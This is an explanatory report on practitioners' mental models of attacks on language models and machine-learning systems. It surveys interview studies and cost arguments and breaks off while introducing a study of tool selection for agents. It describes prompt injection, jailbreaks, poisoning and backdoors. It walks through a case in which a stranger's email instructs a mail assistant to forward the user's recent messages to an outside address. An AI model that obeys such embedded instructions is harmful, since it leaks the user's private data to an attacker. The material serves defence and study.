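# How security practitioners understand language model vulnerabilities

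## What the vulnerabilities are and how researchers study what people know about them

A language model is a program that continues text, and companies now build them into software that searches documents, answers customers, writes code and handles mail. Practitioners, meaning anyone who builds, operates, defends or tests software for a living, have to decide how to protect that software. To predict what can go wrong and what would help, they rely on a mental model, which is a working picture of how the system behaves. What do practitioners believe about attacks on language models, and do those beliefs affect the defences they install?

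In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that many security professionals misunderstand prompt injection, the best-known attack on language models. They think it is similar to SQL injection, an older attack on databases that developers know how to prevent. Someone who believes this will probably look for a complete fix, and may give the model more powers after buying a supposed fix from a vendor. But the claim that many professionals hold this belief is one expert's impression from talking to colleagues, and whether wrong beliefs lead to weak defences needs separate evidence.

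### The attacks

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit how a machine-learning system learns or responds, and of defences against them. The field is older than chatbots, and much of its vocabulary comes from work on classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories such as spam and not spam. The definitions below come from a US government taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), and an interview study, *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2022).

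- Evasion: the attacker alters an input so that a finished model gets it wrong. A spammer who rewords a message until the filter lets it through is doing this.
- Poisoning: the attacker tampers with the training data, or with the training itself, so that the model learns the wrong thing.
- Backdoor: a kind of poisoning with a trigger. The model behaves normally until an input contains a chosen pattern, say a small white square in a photograph, and then gives the output the attacker picked.
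- Membership inference: the attacker works out from a model's answers whether a particular record, such as one patient's file, was in the training data.
- Model stealing: the attacker queries someone else's model and uses the answers to build a copy that performs about as well.

The attacks that dominate discussion of language models are easier to carry out than most of these. In prompt injection, a language model treats text supplied by an attacker as an instruction. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that this takes little technical skill and almost no knowledge of the model. It also introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker who never uses the system directly leaves the text in material the model will read during its work, such as a web page, an email or a tool's output. Until then, most people had assumed that the attacker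 was the person typing. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse.

The three differ in who wrote the hostile text and whose wishes it goes against. The system prompt in the table is the set of standing instructions that an application's developer places before the user's text.

| Attack | Who supplies the text | What gives way | Who usually suffers |
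|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | The limits on what the model may produce | Third parties, or the developer's reputation |
| Direct prompt injection | The user | The system prompt | Whoever runs the application |
| Indirect prompt injection | An outsider | The user's request and the system prompt | The user |

Papers define these terms less consistently than the table suggests. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, allow that a jailbreak can be a subclass of prompt injection, or the goal of one. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, do not distinguish between direct and indirect injection. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) defines a jailbreak as a user's instruction overriding the system's, and prompt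 injection as a tool's output overriding the user's, which leaves no obvious category for direct injection. Ordinary usage is looser still. The software developer Willison (2024) complained that he kept seeing people write "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking.

Practitioners are harder to study because they may use terms such as "prompt injection" differently from researchers. An engineer who says her team has dealt with prompt injection may mean that they installed a filter against offensive answers, which does not stop malicious instructions in an email. An interviewer can find this out only by asking for an example.

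### Why prompt injection is possible

An application with a language model inside it might combine three pieces of text: a system prompt written by the developer, a request typed by the user, and outside content, such as a web page, that the application fetches to meet the request. The application joins them into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that the model processes, with short tags marking where each part begins and where it came from. The model computes a likely next token from the whole sequence, appends it, and repeats. If its output contains a tool call, the surrounding software runs the tool.

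This basic loop doesn't check whether the request to call the tool came from someone authorized to make it. A database engine handles commands and stored values differently, so its designers can enforce the separation. A language model doesn't make this distinction because inside it, as David C puts it, "there is only ever 'next token'".

Developers try to rank the sources by authority. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the usual order, from highest to lowest: the system prompt, the user, the conversation history and tool results. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), OpenAI's published rules for its models give tool results no authority to instruct by default, and Anthropic has a related but looser ranking for Claude. Companies train their models to respect the order, and much of the time the models do. But training only makes a model tend to follow the order, whereas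 an operating system enforces its rules and can refuse a program access to a file however the program words its request.

Wording does affect how a language model processes text, and Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different source tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening that included passages in the style of the model's private reasoning. The classifier gave these passages an 85% probability of being reasoning when the tags were correct, 83% when all tags were removed, and 85% when the entire conversation was tagged as coming from the user. In this conversation, the result depended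 on the style of the passages and hardly at all on their tags.

That result comes from a case study of a single open model. The same team also tried 1,000 times to make an agent (a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools) leak data. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the classifier measured the least confusion about the source, and 70% of the time when it measured the most. This steep correlation is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it.

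Even with better labels, another difficulty would remain, because whether a message is an instruction or data depends on what the user wants done with it. An email that the user wants summarised is data. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list replying to an email "with the information the sender is requesting" among a mail assistant's ordinary jobs. In that case the user wants the assistant to take direction from the email to some extent, and no tag on the email can specify how far.

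For reasons like these, David C expects that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reports that OpenAI took much the same view of attacks on its browser agent that month. Both views are expert judgements about the current kind of model rather than proofs.

### A worked example: the assistant that reads and sends mail

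Maria asks her assistant to summarise this morning's unread mail. The assistant can read her inbox and send messages in her name. One unread message, from a stranger, advertises a bake sale and ends with a request for any AI assistant reading it to forward the three most recent messages in the inbox to an outside address.

1. The application fetches the unread mail and places it after Maria's request. Nothing has gone wrong yet, since a summary requires something to read the mail.
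2. The model treats the last line as a thing to do, when it should have been a thing to report. This is the first misplaced trust: a stranger's sentence now has Maria's authority.
3. The model produces a call to the sending tool, and the application runs it, because the call comes from Maria's assistant, logged in as Maria. This is the second misplaced trust. The application has taken the model's output as proof of what Maria wants.

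Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges can manipulate into acting for them. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because the usual fixes are not available.

Such messages also occur in practice. Course slides from UT Austin cite EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability through which one email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send files out. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two indexes of internet-facing servers, and confirmed about 15,300 embedded instructions to language models. Most were not attempts at theft. The most common template told the model to return random numbers, and many site owners seemed to be trying to detect or repel automated visitors. In the team's summarising tests, models followed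 the instructions in at most 8% of trials. The search relied on known phrases, so it will have missed instructions worded in new ways.

Maria's request did not need the sending tool. If the application had withheld it for this task, the stranger could have done nothing worse than spoil the summary. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives a more general rule that an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three properties in one session: it reads untrustworthy material, it can reach private data, or it can change things and communicate with the outside. Maria's assistant has all three. Its designer could restrict it to mail from trusted senders, keep private data away from it, or allow it to send mail only if the recipient is approved or Maria has checked the draft.

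None of these defenses is complete. Tired people approve things without reading them, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that even a careful reader can miss data encoded in invisible characters. Restricting recipients to colleagues stops the leak, but an attacker can still forge a note to get a colleague to approve something. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also discuss having the assistant commit to a list of actions before it opens any mail. The bake-sale message then cannot add a "send" step to a summary, but if Maria had asked for a reply, the message could still influence the reply's contents. Having a second model without tools read the untrusted text in isolation has a similar weakness, because an attacker can influence what that model returns.

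The example also shows how a mental model could lead to a particular defence. A practitioner who thinks of prompt injection as a bad phrase will add a guardrail, a filter that checks the model's inputs or outputs. One who thinks of the assistant as a deputy whom any stranger can persuade will remove the sending tool. Telltale phrases may also be getting rarer. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation con artists use on people.

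### How researchers get at a mental model

Researchers can't observe a mental model directly, so they infer it from what people say, draw and do. The concept of mental models comes from cognitive science. Specialists in usable security have applied it to encryption, smart homes and cryptocurrency, and other researchers have used it to study how people make sense of machine-learning systems. A study by Bieringer and colleagues, which they believed was the first to examine mental models of adversarial machine learning, illustrates the method.

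The researchers used semi-structured interviews, in which every participant gets the same core questions and the interviewer is free to follow up. The fifteen participants worked at European start-ups, and sessions lasted 40 minutes on average. Each participant described one of their own machine-learning projects, drew its parts on a shared digital whiteboard, and discussed the threats to it. The interviewers then presented descriptions of particular attacks and asked how each would play out in that project. A questionnaire about participants' familiarity with named attacks came last, because seeing a list of attacks at the start would have influenced their answers. This order let the researchers distinguish threats that participants raised themselves from those they recognised only when prompted.

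Drawings reveal gaps that spoken explanations can hide. For example, a developer might sketch Maria's assistant as a box for the user and a box for the model, leaving out the inbox through which an attack could arrive. Some studies also ask people to think aloud while they work through a task such as reviewing a design. This brings out assumptions they would never think to report, but it also slows them down and may well make them more careful than usual.

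The researchers then code the transcripts by attaching short labels to passages, grouping the labels into categories, and looking for patterns across people. Bieringer and colleagues produced 77 codes for the interviews and 44 for the drawings. Two people coded the material independently, agreeing on 989 interview codes and disagreeing on 136. Because some agreement would occur by chance, researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The interviews scored 0.71, which is conventionally considered substantial. Kappa measures whether the coders interpreted passages the same way, not whether participants meant what the coders understood or would act on it.

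Researchers stop interviewing at saturation, the point where further interviews bring up nothing new. In this study, no new topics came up after eight interviews, and the team stopped at fifteen. But saturation applies only to the kinds of people a study has recruited. Two multinational companies turned the team down, and nine of the fourteen participants who gave their education had a doctorate. An engineer at a bank, for example, could have added a good deal even if more start-up researchers had added nothing.

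### What fifteen to twenty-five interviews can show

A small sample is fairly good for finding the range of beliefs. If one practitioner in ten holds some mistaken idea, fifteen interviews with randomly chosen practitioners have about a 21% chance (0.9¹⁵) of missing it, and twenty-five have about a 7% chance. If one in five holds it, fifteen interviews have less than a 4% chance of missing it. Interviews also reveal the reasons behind a belief, which a tick-box survey mostly cannot.

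Interview studies are bad at showing how common a belief is. If 4 out of 15 people express it, the 95% confidence interval for the wider population runs from about 8% to 55%, so the belief could be rare or held by a majority. The calculation also assumes random sampling, which no interview study of this kind uses. Participants are people whom the researchers could reach, whose employers agreed, and who were willing to talk about security, so a count of their answers describes only them. Bieringer and colleagues call their own sample too small for general claims about application areas.

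### Awareness, understanding, concern and defence

Studies of practitioners often report that people "know about" an attack, which can mean at least four things.

Awareness of an attack means having heard of it, which a researcher can measure with a list of names. Understanding means being able to explain how the attack works and predict what would happen in a new case. A fair test of understanding would be to ask what the bake-sale message could still do once Maria's assistant has lost its sending tool. Someone who answers "nothing" has missed that the message could still spoil the summary. People can also recognise a term but misunderstand it, as when one of the start-up participants heard "backdoor" and thought of tampered software libraries.

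Concern is a judgement about whether an attack matters in a practitioner's own setting, and it does not always match understanding. An engineer may understand membership inference well and not worry about it because her training data is public. Another may worry a great deal about "AI attacks" he could not describe. Researchers therefore need to know a person's reasons before they can judge whether a low level of concern is an error.

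Defence is what the system has in place. It does not always follow from the other three. A team may check its training data by hand for quality and so make poisoning harder without having thought about an attacker. Another team may worry about an attack and have a budget, but install something that doesn't address it. Interviews and surveys record only the defences that people report, so researchers have to inspect the software to learn which ones are running.

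## Interviews with machine-learning teams before language model applications spread

Three interview studies asked practitioners about attacks on machine learning when few of them had a language model to protect. The participants were building systems such as sales forecasts, image classifiers and speech recognition. The interviewers asked about poisoning, evasion, model stealing and membership inference, but not about prompt injection. The studies therefore record how people reasoned about an older kind of system, but they remain useful because they show why competent people left systems undefended.

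The interview dates are approximate. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft published first, in 2020, and probably held their interviews in 2019 or the first weeks of 2020. Bieringer and colleagues had to interview remotely because of the COVID-19 pandemic, probably in 2020 or 2021. Mink, Kaur and colleagues used a definition from that study and presented their results in August 2023, so they held their interviews between 2021 and early 2023, a period that includes ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

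### Microsoft's interviews at 28 organisations

*Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews at 28 organisations with the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure. At smaller organisations, one person sometimes held both roles. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees. About four in five worked in fields where security matters more than usual: ten in cybersecurity, five in healthcare, four in government, and a few in banking and consultancy. All had fairly mature investments in machine learning, most were in the United States or Europe, and none was a start-up.

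The interviewers read out a list of eleven attacks and asked which one would hurt the organisation most.

| Attack | Organisations choosing it |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Model stealing | 6 |
| Model inversion (reconstructing private training data from a model's answers) | 4 |
| A backdoored model | 4 |
| Membership inference | 3 |
| Adversarial examples (inputs altered for evasion) | 2 |
| Any of the other five | 0 |

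The choices add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations, so at least one count is wrong. The counts also record only each organisation's first choice, and one that picked poisoning may have feared theft nearly as much. The order is still notable because academic research had concentrated on evasion, which these organisations put near the bottom. Kumar and colleagues suspect that poisoning came first because people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had taught to post racist messages in 2016. One financial firm that recommended products to its customers cited Tay as what it feared.

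Few organisations were ready to act on these fears. Twenty-two of the 25 that gave a usable answer said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Five of the 28 claimed a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and six were prepared to assign staff to it. One security analyst, whose daily problems were targeted phishing and malware, said that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

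All 28 organisations knew the Security Development Lifecycle, a routine for catching flaws while developers write and release ordinary software. Kumar and colleagues went through it step by step and found that most steps had no good counterpart for machine learning. Developers had no shared catalogue of attacks to search and little guidance on writing secure code. Nobody scored the severity of a flaw in a model, and responders had no playbook for an attack in progress. An ordinary server can log every program it starts, which lets analysts search later for unusual ones, but they had no comparable way to inspect a machine-learning system. This list comes partly from the researchers' own comparison, and the interviewees did not ask for every item on it.

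Many security analysts in the interviews judged machine-learning libraries as they would older software. They assumed that popular libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch already resisted these attacks, because the large companies that published them must have tested them. That assumption is sensible for an encryption library, but a library for training models can be free of bugs and still produce a model that misclassifies a slightly altered picture. Ten organisations used machine learning as a service, and one respondent expected the provider to supply robust algorithms.

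Large, security-minded organisations like those interviewed ought to be better prepared than most, so their lack of tools probably understates the problem elsewhere. Their ranking of attacks is harder to generalise, because a cybersecurity company faces determined attackers that a food-processing company does not.

### What start-up engineers drew

Bieringer and colleagues interviewed fifteen people at eleven companies with fewer than 200 employees, the kind of company that the Microsoft study had left out. Eight of the participants were managers. On an eight-question quiz about machine learning, participants averaged 6.64 correct answers, where guessing would have given 2.66. Of the fourteen who filled in the questionnaire, only six had studied security, and only six listed it among their company's goals for its models, compared with thirteen who listed performance.

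Two of the drawings show how much participants could differ. A man at a business-intelligence company sketched his whole application, with the model as one part of it. When the interviewers described particular attacks, he added them in different colours, with arrows to show how an attack would move through the system. He marked the input, where a competitor might corrupt the labelled data, and the output, where a customer might ask the interface so many questions that the answers revealed the model. A participant at a healthcare company, who said "We do not really protect the machine learning part," drew a row of components joined by arrows. A red star marks the most important component, and the drawing shows no attacks.

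Both participants had doctorates and had taken courses in machine learning, and the first had also read about security. Across the group, however, self-reported knowledge was a poor guide to what participants understood. One with no security training correctly explained that someone could send 100,000 images to a model, collect the results and use them to build a copy. Another, who reported taking a full course on adversarial machine learning, spoke as though poisoning were a problem for neural networks in particular.

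The first main finding was that participants did not clearly separate attacks on machine learning from ordinary security threats. When asked about evasion, one talked about how the company deployed its model and "which keys we use". Another thought membership inference would require logging in to the company's computers, although the attack needs only the model's answers. A third thought an attacker would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure to poison the data, although poisoned data could arrive in a user's upload.

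Participants confused attacks on models with ordinary security threats only to a limited extent. To check whether people used the two interchangeably, Bieringer and colleagues counted how often their interview codes for similar harms occurred together. Model stealing and theft of code occurred together six times, and membership inference and data breaches only twice, although eleven participants had brought up data breaches. People also treated the two kinds of threat differently. Thirteen of the fifteen participants mentioned a defence, and all thirteen mentioned an ordinary one such as passwords or encryption. Eight mentioned a measure that makes attacks on a model harder, but they had often adopted it for another reason. For example, one team retrained its model to improve accuracy. Participants took ordinary threats for granted, but seven doubted that a real attacker would have the motive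 or ability to attack their model, and four regarded such attacks as someone else's problem.

The second finding was that participants drew the model as part of a larger system, whereas academic papers on attacks usually study a single model in isolation. Eleven participants presented their project as a sequence of steps, six described several models or pipelines, and five placed the pipeline inside a larger product. One explained that the models "are chained one after the other".

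The counts behind this second finding come straight from the interviews, but choosing them as the main thing to report was a matter of interpretation. The abstract of an earlier draft, *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2021), lists four findings, and the contrast between models and workflows is not among them. Both versions include the confusion between the two kinds of security.

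One participant in these interviews, who worked on computational linguistics, said his company could not make much use of generated text because of "potential adversarial behavior", so he had left the feature out. Another, who worked in cybersecurity, had seen plenty of criminals exploit gaps in AI systems for semi-automated fraud, and thought they had probably never heard of adversarial machine learning. So attackers were already deliberately getting around models without the methods in the research papers.

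### Why a competent engineer installs nothing

Researchers already knew that teams rarely defended their models, and Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) investigated why in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*. They recruited 21 data scientists and engineers through Upwork, a website for freelancers, and paid each $89 for an interview that lasted 80 minutes on average. The advertisement didn't mention security, which should have avoided attracting mainly people already interested in it. Participants lived on five continents. They were younger and less academic than the start-up group, with eleven holding only a bachelor's degree and two holding a doctorate. Nearly half had never heard of adversarial machine learning, and only one had implemented a defence against it.

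Mink and colleagues sort the obstacles into three stages: learning that the attacks exist, judging the risk to one's own system, and adding a defence. A person can do well at any of these stages and still leave the system vulnerable to attack.

Machine learning produces far more new material than anyone can read, so practitioners learn what their projects, employers and degrees require. For the participants, this almost never included attacks. Company security training covered passwords and phishing. Research papers were difficult even for people who read them regularly, and several participants had found the subject only by chance, in a podcast or on Reddit. Three had met it in a university course and could each name a threat, but none of the three could describe a concrete defence. Practitioners who think the danger is that somebody will copy the database will not look for a way to limit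 what a model reveals about its training data. One participant said the main issue was that the data should not leak, and that nothing about the model itself was a concern.

People who have heard of the attacks then have to judge whether their own system is exposed, and the usual tests do not help much. Teams measure accuracy on ordinary data, but a model can score very well and still be easy to fool. One participant also offered colleagues a treat if they could break his model with any input they liked, which is a good habit but unlikely to find the small, calculated changes that an attacker's software would find. Once the models were running, some teams watched for falling accuracy or changes in the incoming data, but none watched for attacks. This monitoring might have revealed a poisoning attack that wrecked performance, but an occasional evasion would probably have looked like an ordinary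 mistake.

The most obvious problem at this stage was that practitioners held mistaken beliefs about attacks. Attackers can often construct adversarial examples by querying a model and studying its answers. One participant, whose company let outsiders query its models over the internet, thought an attacker would first have to break into the company's backend, and so considered the risk small. Another, who worked with sensitive financial data, trusted the security team to stop any attack before it reached the models. But clients had permission to query those models, so a firewall would let their queries through, and a dishonest client could use the answers to extract information about the training data. A team that trusts its firewall to prevent this leak has no reason to add a defense that would limit it, such as differential privacy, which uses carefully measured randomness so that answers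 reveal little about any one record.

Even a practitioner who understands the risk may be unable to address it alone. Poisoned data enters a system during collection, but the damage appears only when the finished model is in use, and different teams often handled these stages. A data engineer said his team knew little about what the modellers were going to build, and several data scientists did not know what checks their data had been through. Security specialists were even further removed from the work. Nobody was assigned to protect the model, so participants gave that responsibility to web developers, the IT department or the owner of the company. Deadlines and budgets also left no room for it. An analyst said a bank would not accept lower accuracy because it loses money. Most participants would have looked for a ready-made package, but none of the 21 knew of any, although several existed.

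Practitioners have to get past all three stages to end up with a defence. If, for illustration, half of those who reach each stage get past it, one in eight practitioners ends up with a defence. A course that taught everyone about the attacks but changed nothing else would raise this to one in four.

The evidence for the last stage, installing defences, is weaker than for the first two. Participants could report from experience what they had learned and how they tested their models. But 20 of the 21 had never installed a defence, so much of what they said about installing one was prediction, sometimes about a problem they had first heard of an hour earlier. Deadlines and divided responsibility are believable obstacles, but the interviews cannot show how many defences a company would install if it removed those obstacles.

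### Which beliefs were mistakes

Some of the views in these interviews that differ from the research literature were misconceptions, but not all. One misconception was that evasion requires access to the backend, which led someone to overlook an exposed system. Another was that membership inference requires a login.

One participant answered a question about evasion by mentioning keys, which Bieringer and colleagues took as a sign that he or she had drifted from machine learning into classical security. But if outsiders need a key to query a model, the key makes evasion harder, because an attacker without one cannot try out inputs. The participant would be wrong only in supposing that keys also stop a customer who has one. Bieringer and colleagues leave open whether practitioners should treat the two kinds of security separately.

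Thinking in workflows is often the sounder view, though it is easily dismissed as vague. Attackers target products, and a product's weak point may be the upload form or the labelling process. In Maria's mail assistant, it was the sending tool. But people who see the whole workflow can't always identify specific threats. When asked to specify one, a start-up participant could only say that threats were everywhere, internal and external. How much of the system people see may also depend on where they work. Managers at small start-ups could draw all of it, while many of the freelancers knew only the part they worked on.

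Doubts about attackers' motives are harder to assess. A participant in healthcare asked what anyone would gain by fooling the company's model. That is the right question, and for some products an attacker would gain very little. Another participant dismissed poisoning because the company had not seen much of it, which is weaker reasoning if nobody was looking for it.

### The argument against robust models

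The bank that refused to give up accuracy has some academic support. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) argues that most companies should not build robust models, meaning models an attacker cannot reliably steer. Robust training can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, and the resulting model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

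Their cost model compares the two options. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of predictions that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. An ordinary error costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. Assume that every attack on the ordinary model works, and that the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as it gets anything else wrong. The expected costs per prediction are then:

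- Ordinary model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp
- Robust model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the two options break even at z = Ap. With 95% accuracy (A) and attacks making up 1% of predictions (p), the robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy (z), so it has to be at least 94.05% accurate. The extra cost of training raises the required accuracy further.

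For most threats, Raff and colleagues recommend cheaper measures outside the model. A company can cryptographically sign each piece of training data and its label to detect later tampering. It can require an account or a key for access to predictions. It can also have people check a random sample of predictions, which helps to estimate p. If the checkers can recognise an attack and find none in 300 predictions, the company can be about 95% confident that attacks make up less than 1% of the total.

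One case that Raff and colleagues discuss is a fraud in China in which criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a tax office's face recognition and obtained $77 million. A better face recogniser might have helped, but registering people in person and issuing them cryptographic keys would have removed the reliance on faces. In another case, researchers got malware past the antivirus product Cylance by adding strings of text that the product associated with harmless files. Anyone could buy the product and take it apart, and Raff and colleagues accept that a more robust model was one of the few workable remedies in this case.

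The conclusion depends heavily on the values used in the formula. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the robust model can lose 8.7 points instead of 0.95. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for instance when a fraudster moves a loan abroad. The values they assign to each type of attack, such as "low" or "approximately zero", also rest partly on their own judgement. They rate poisoning as unrealistic or impractical for the average company, although Microsoft's interviewees feared it most. Mink and colleagues also cite a case in which attackers poisoned the malware-detection service VirusTotal.

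The shortage of recorded attacks is also weaker evidence than it looks. None of the 21 freelancers monitored models for attacks, so less obvious ones could have gone unrecorded. Raff and colleagues also exclude attacks carried out by hand from their case studies, including the one on Tay. That makes sense in a paper about algorithmic attacks, but manual attacks can cost a company just as much, and a similar rule would exclude many prompt injections.

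They also make exceptions to their advice, saying that governments, banks and companies that supply models to others should take robustness seriously. Such organizations make up a fair part of the Microsoft sample and include some of the freelancers' employers.

A team that has weighed the risk and turned down robust training may well have made a good decision, but few of the people interviewed had weighed the risk. Even inexpensive defenses such as signing data or limiting queries depend on someone knowing what the attack is and where it would enter. Raff and colleagues recommend that the companies most at risk begin by assessing their models. The participant who believed that attackers needed access to the backend could not have done that assessment properly.

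## Interviews with people who use, build and test language model systems

By 2025, researchers could find many practitioners who worked with language models every day. The interviews cover four kinds of work: watching for cyberattacks, choosing tools for an agent, building agents, and red teaming (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses). Only one of the studies tested whether people could recognise an attack. The others asked mainly about daily work, and participants mentioned their beliefs about attacks while describing it.

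### Staff who watch for cyberattacks

A security operations centre (SOC) is an organisation's team for detecting and responding to cyberattacks. Its analysts read large numbers of alerts, many of them false alarms, so they have an obvious use for software that can read and summarise. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 SOC practitioners at 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Seven were analysts, nine were engineers, three were red teamers and six were managers or heads of security. The researchers turned away three applicants who had never used a language model. Most participants lived in Western Europe. All took part unpaid, so they were probably more interested in the subject than the average analyst.

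The interviews lasted 79 minutes on average, and participants spent much of that time working on a shared digital whiteboard. They began by listing any uses they could think of for a language model in security work, and placed each one on a grid according to its impact and feasibility. They then chose one use and drew a flowchart of an ideal workflow, showing which steps the model would handle. The interviewer asked them to argue against their own design. Only then did the interviewer present five risks and ask how serious and how likely each would be in that workflow:

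- Hallucination: the model makes something up.
- Bias: its training data or outputs lead to skewed priorities.
- Drift: its performance worsens as circumstances change.
- Over-reliance: staff stop checking its work.
- Data leakage: it exposes sensitive information.

Over-reliance was the highest-rated risk in almost every interview. Participants feared that a tired or hurried analyst would accept a wrong answer and let an intruder through. One manager said this might happen without anyone deciding on it, as staff find that the tool works, skip a review because skipping is easier, and then skip it "again and again". A few participants admitted that they did not always check the output. Most also thought a hallucination could do critical damage, and they rated the impact of a leak as high because SOCs handle material such as patient records and customer logs. They disagreed about how serious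 bias was, depending on whether they expected it to hide attacks, and generally considered drift manageable.

Earlier research on security operations centers found that false alarms were a major complaint. But most participants in these interviews wanted a language model to lean towards false alarms, because a person can dismiss one, whereas a missed attack may do far more damage. One head of security said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks."

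### An attack that was not on the list

Thurner and colleagues deliberately left prompt injection off their list because they wanted to discuss the consequences of using a language model, and prompt injection is a technique for causing those consequences. Many participants brought it up anyway, along with data poisoning, and the researchers reported attacks on the model as an additional risk.

This is better evidence of awareness than a ticked box on a questionnaire, because nobody gave the interviewees the term. They defend networks for a living and had been asked at length what could go wrong with a language model. "Many" comes from a scale of verbal labels that Thurner and colleagues use in place of exact counts.

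Participants' views on these attacks varied considerably. An analyst warned that prompt injection could "completely take over individual LLMs" and said that no reliable defence existed, a view close to that of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The red teamers worried most about models with powerful permissions. One had found a misconfigured Copilot assistant that gave access to every employee's salary, though this was an access control mistake and required no injection.

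An engineer thought the risk was high for a model that the public can reach and lower for a private one. That view is reasonable for direct prompt injection but less so for indirect injection, particularly in a SOC, where much of the material to be read comes from attackers. One participant's team had built an application in which a language model analysed more than 300 emails that had got past the spam filter, so an attacker could put text in front of the model by sending an email.

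### Blaming the data

Many participants said they did not understand what language models can do. An engineer who used them every day said, "I don't fully understand LLMs." A red teamer said that technical people struggle too, and expect abilities the models don't have.

The participants were more confident about why the models failed. About half attributed hallucinations to missing context, meaning that the SOC had not given the model the right information about its systems and customers. One manager described a model that kept flagging the nightly backups as suspicious, because large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night look like data theft and the model had no information that the backups were scheduled. More context would probably have fixed that, but a model can also invent things when its input contains the relevant facts, so missing context doesn't explain every hallucination.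 A head of security said that a technical system has no bias unless somebody implements it. However, a model can pick up bias from its training data without anyone intending it. Thurner and colleagues caution that SOC experts are not experts on language models and may get the causes of some failures wrong.

These explanations affect which safeguards people want. In almost every interview, someone suggested retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model before it answers. This can reduce errors caused by missing facts, but it does not help a model distinguish instructions from data, and it gives outsiders another way to attack the system if they can write to any of the documents. A practitioner who thinks of the model as a good analyst with a poor briefing may overlook these limitations.

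Only one participant reported using retrieval in practice. Several proposed fine-tuning (training an existing model further on specialised data), but none had done it. They said their teams lacked the data, resources or expertise. Most participants described human review as a safeguard already in use, but over-reliance on language models would weaken it.

### Does running the model in-house remove the risk?

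All but one of the participants distrusted the companies that provide language models. Almost all thought an organisation could easily deal with the danger of leaking data by running the model on its own servers. One head of security called leakage "not a big risk when self-hosting or running models locally" and compared it to the daily business of running other security software. A red teamer disagreed, saying that a self-hosted model "is still a target for attackers".

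They were talking about different dangers. Suppose Maria's employer moved her mail assistant onto its own server. The model provider would no longer receive her mail, which would improve her privacy. But the bake-sale message would still arrive in her inbox, the model would still read it, and the assistant could still send mail. In-house hosting changes which companies handle the data, but it doesn't change who can put text in front of the model or what the model can do afterwards.

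Most of these participants suggested in-house hosting as an answer to leakage because leakage was the risk on the card in front of them, so it would be unfair to conclude that they believed hosting stops prompt injection. However, prompt injection can itself cause a leak. Someone who considers leakage solved after moving the model in-house has addressed exposure to the provider but overlooked outsiders who could inject a prompt by email.

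Participants' practice also differed from their preferences. Nineteen of the 25 reported using commercial cloud services, such as ChatGPT, in their SOCs. This may be less inconsistent than it looks, because a careful team could use a cloud service to summarise published threat reports and keep customer logs away from it. One participant's company had a policy limiting what staff could enter, but another head of security said employees were forwarding data to their private email accounts so that they could paste it into ChatGPT. Thurner and colleagues did not record which data went to which service, so it is unclear how many of the 19 were taking the risk they had described. Several participants said that competition left them little choice about adopting the technology.

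Banks may have similar problems. *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance* (Karaosman, Rizvani and Pekaric, 2026) draws on six interviews and 14 survey responses, and reports unauthorised use of public AI tools and little security for the AI models themselves.

### Choosing tools for an agent

Interviews depend on what people say they would notice. In *Beyond the Protocol*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2025) gave 20 people a practical task before interviewing them. The task involved the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data. Developers package tools as "MCP servers", which users pick from public listing sites much as they pick phone apps. Each server comes with descriptions of its tools, which the model reads to decide when to use them.

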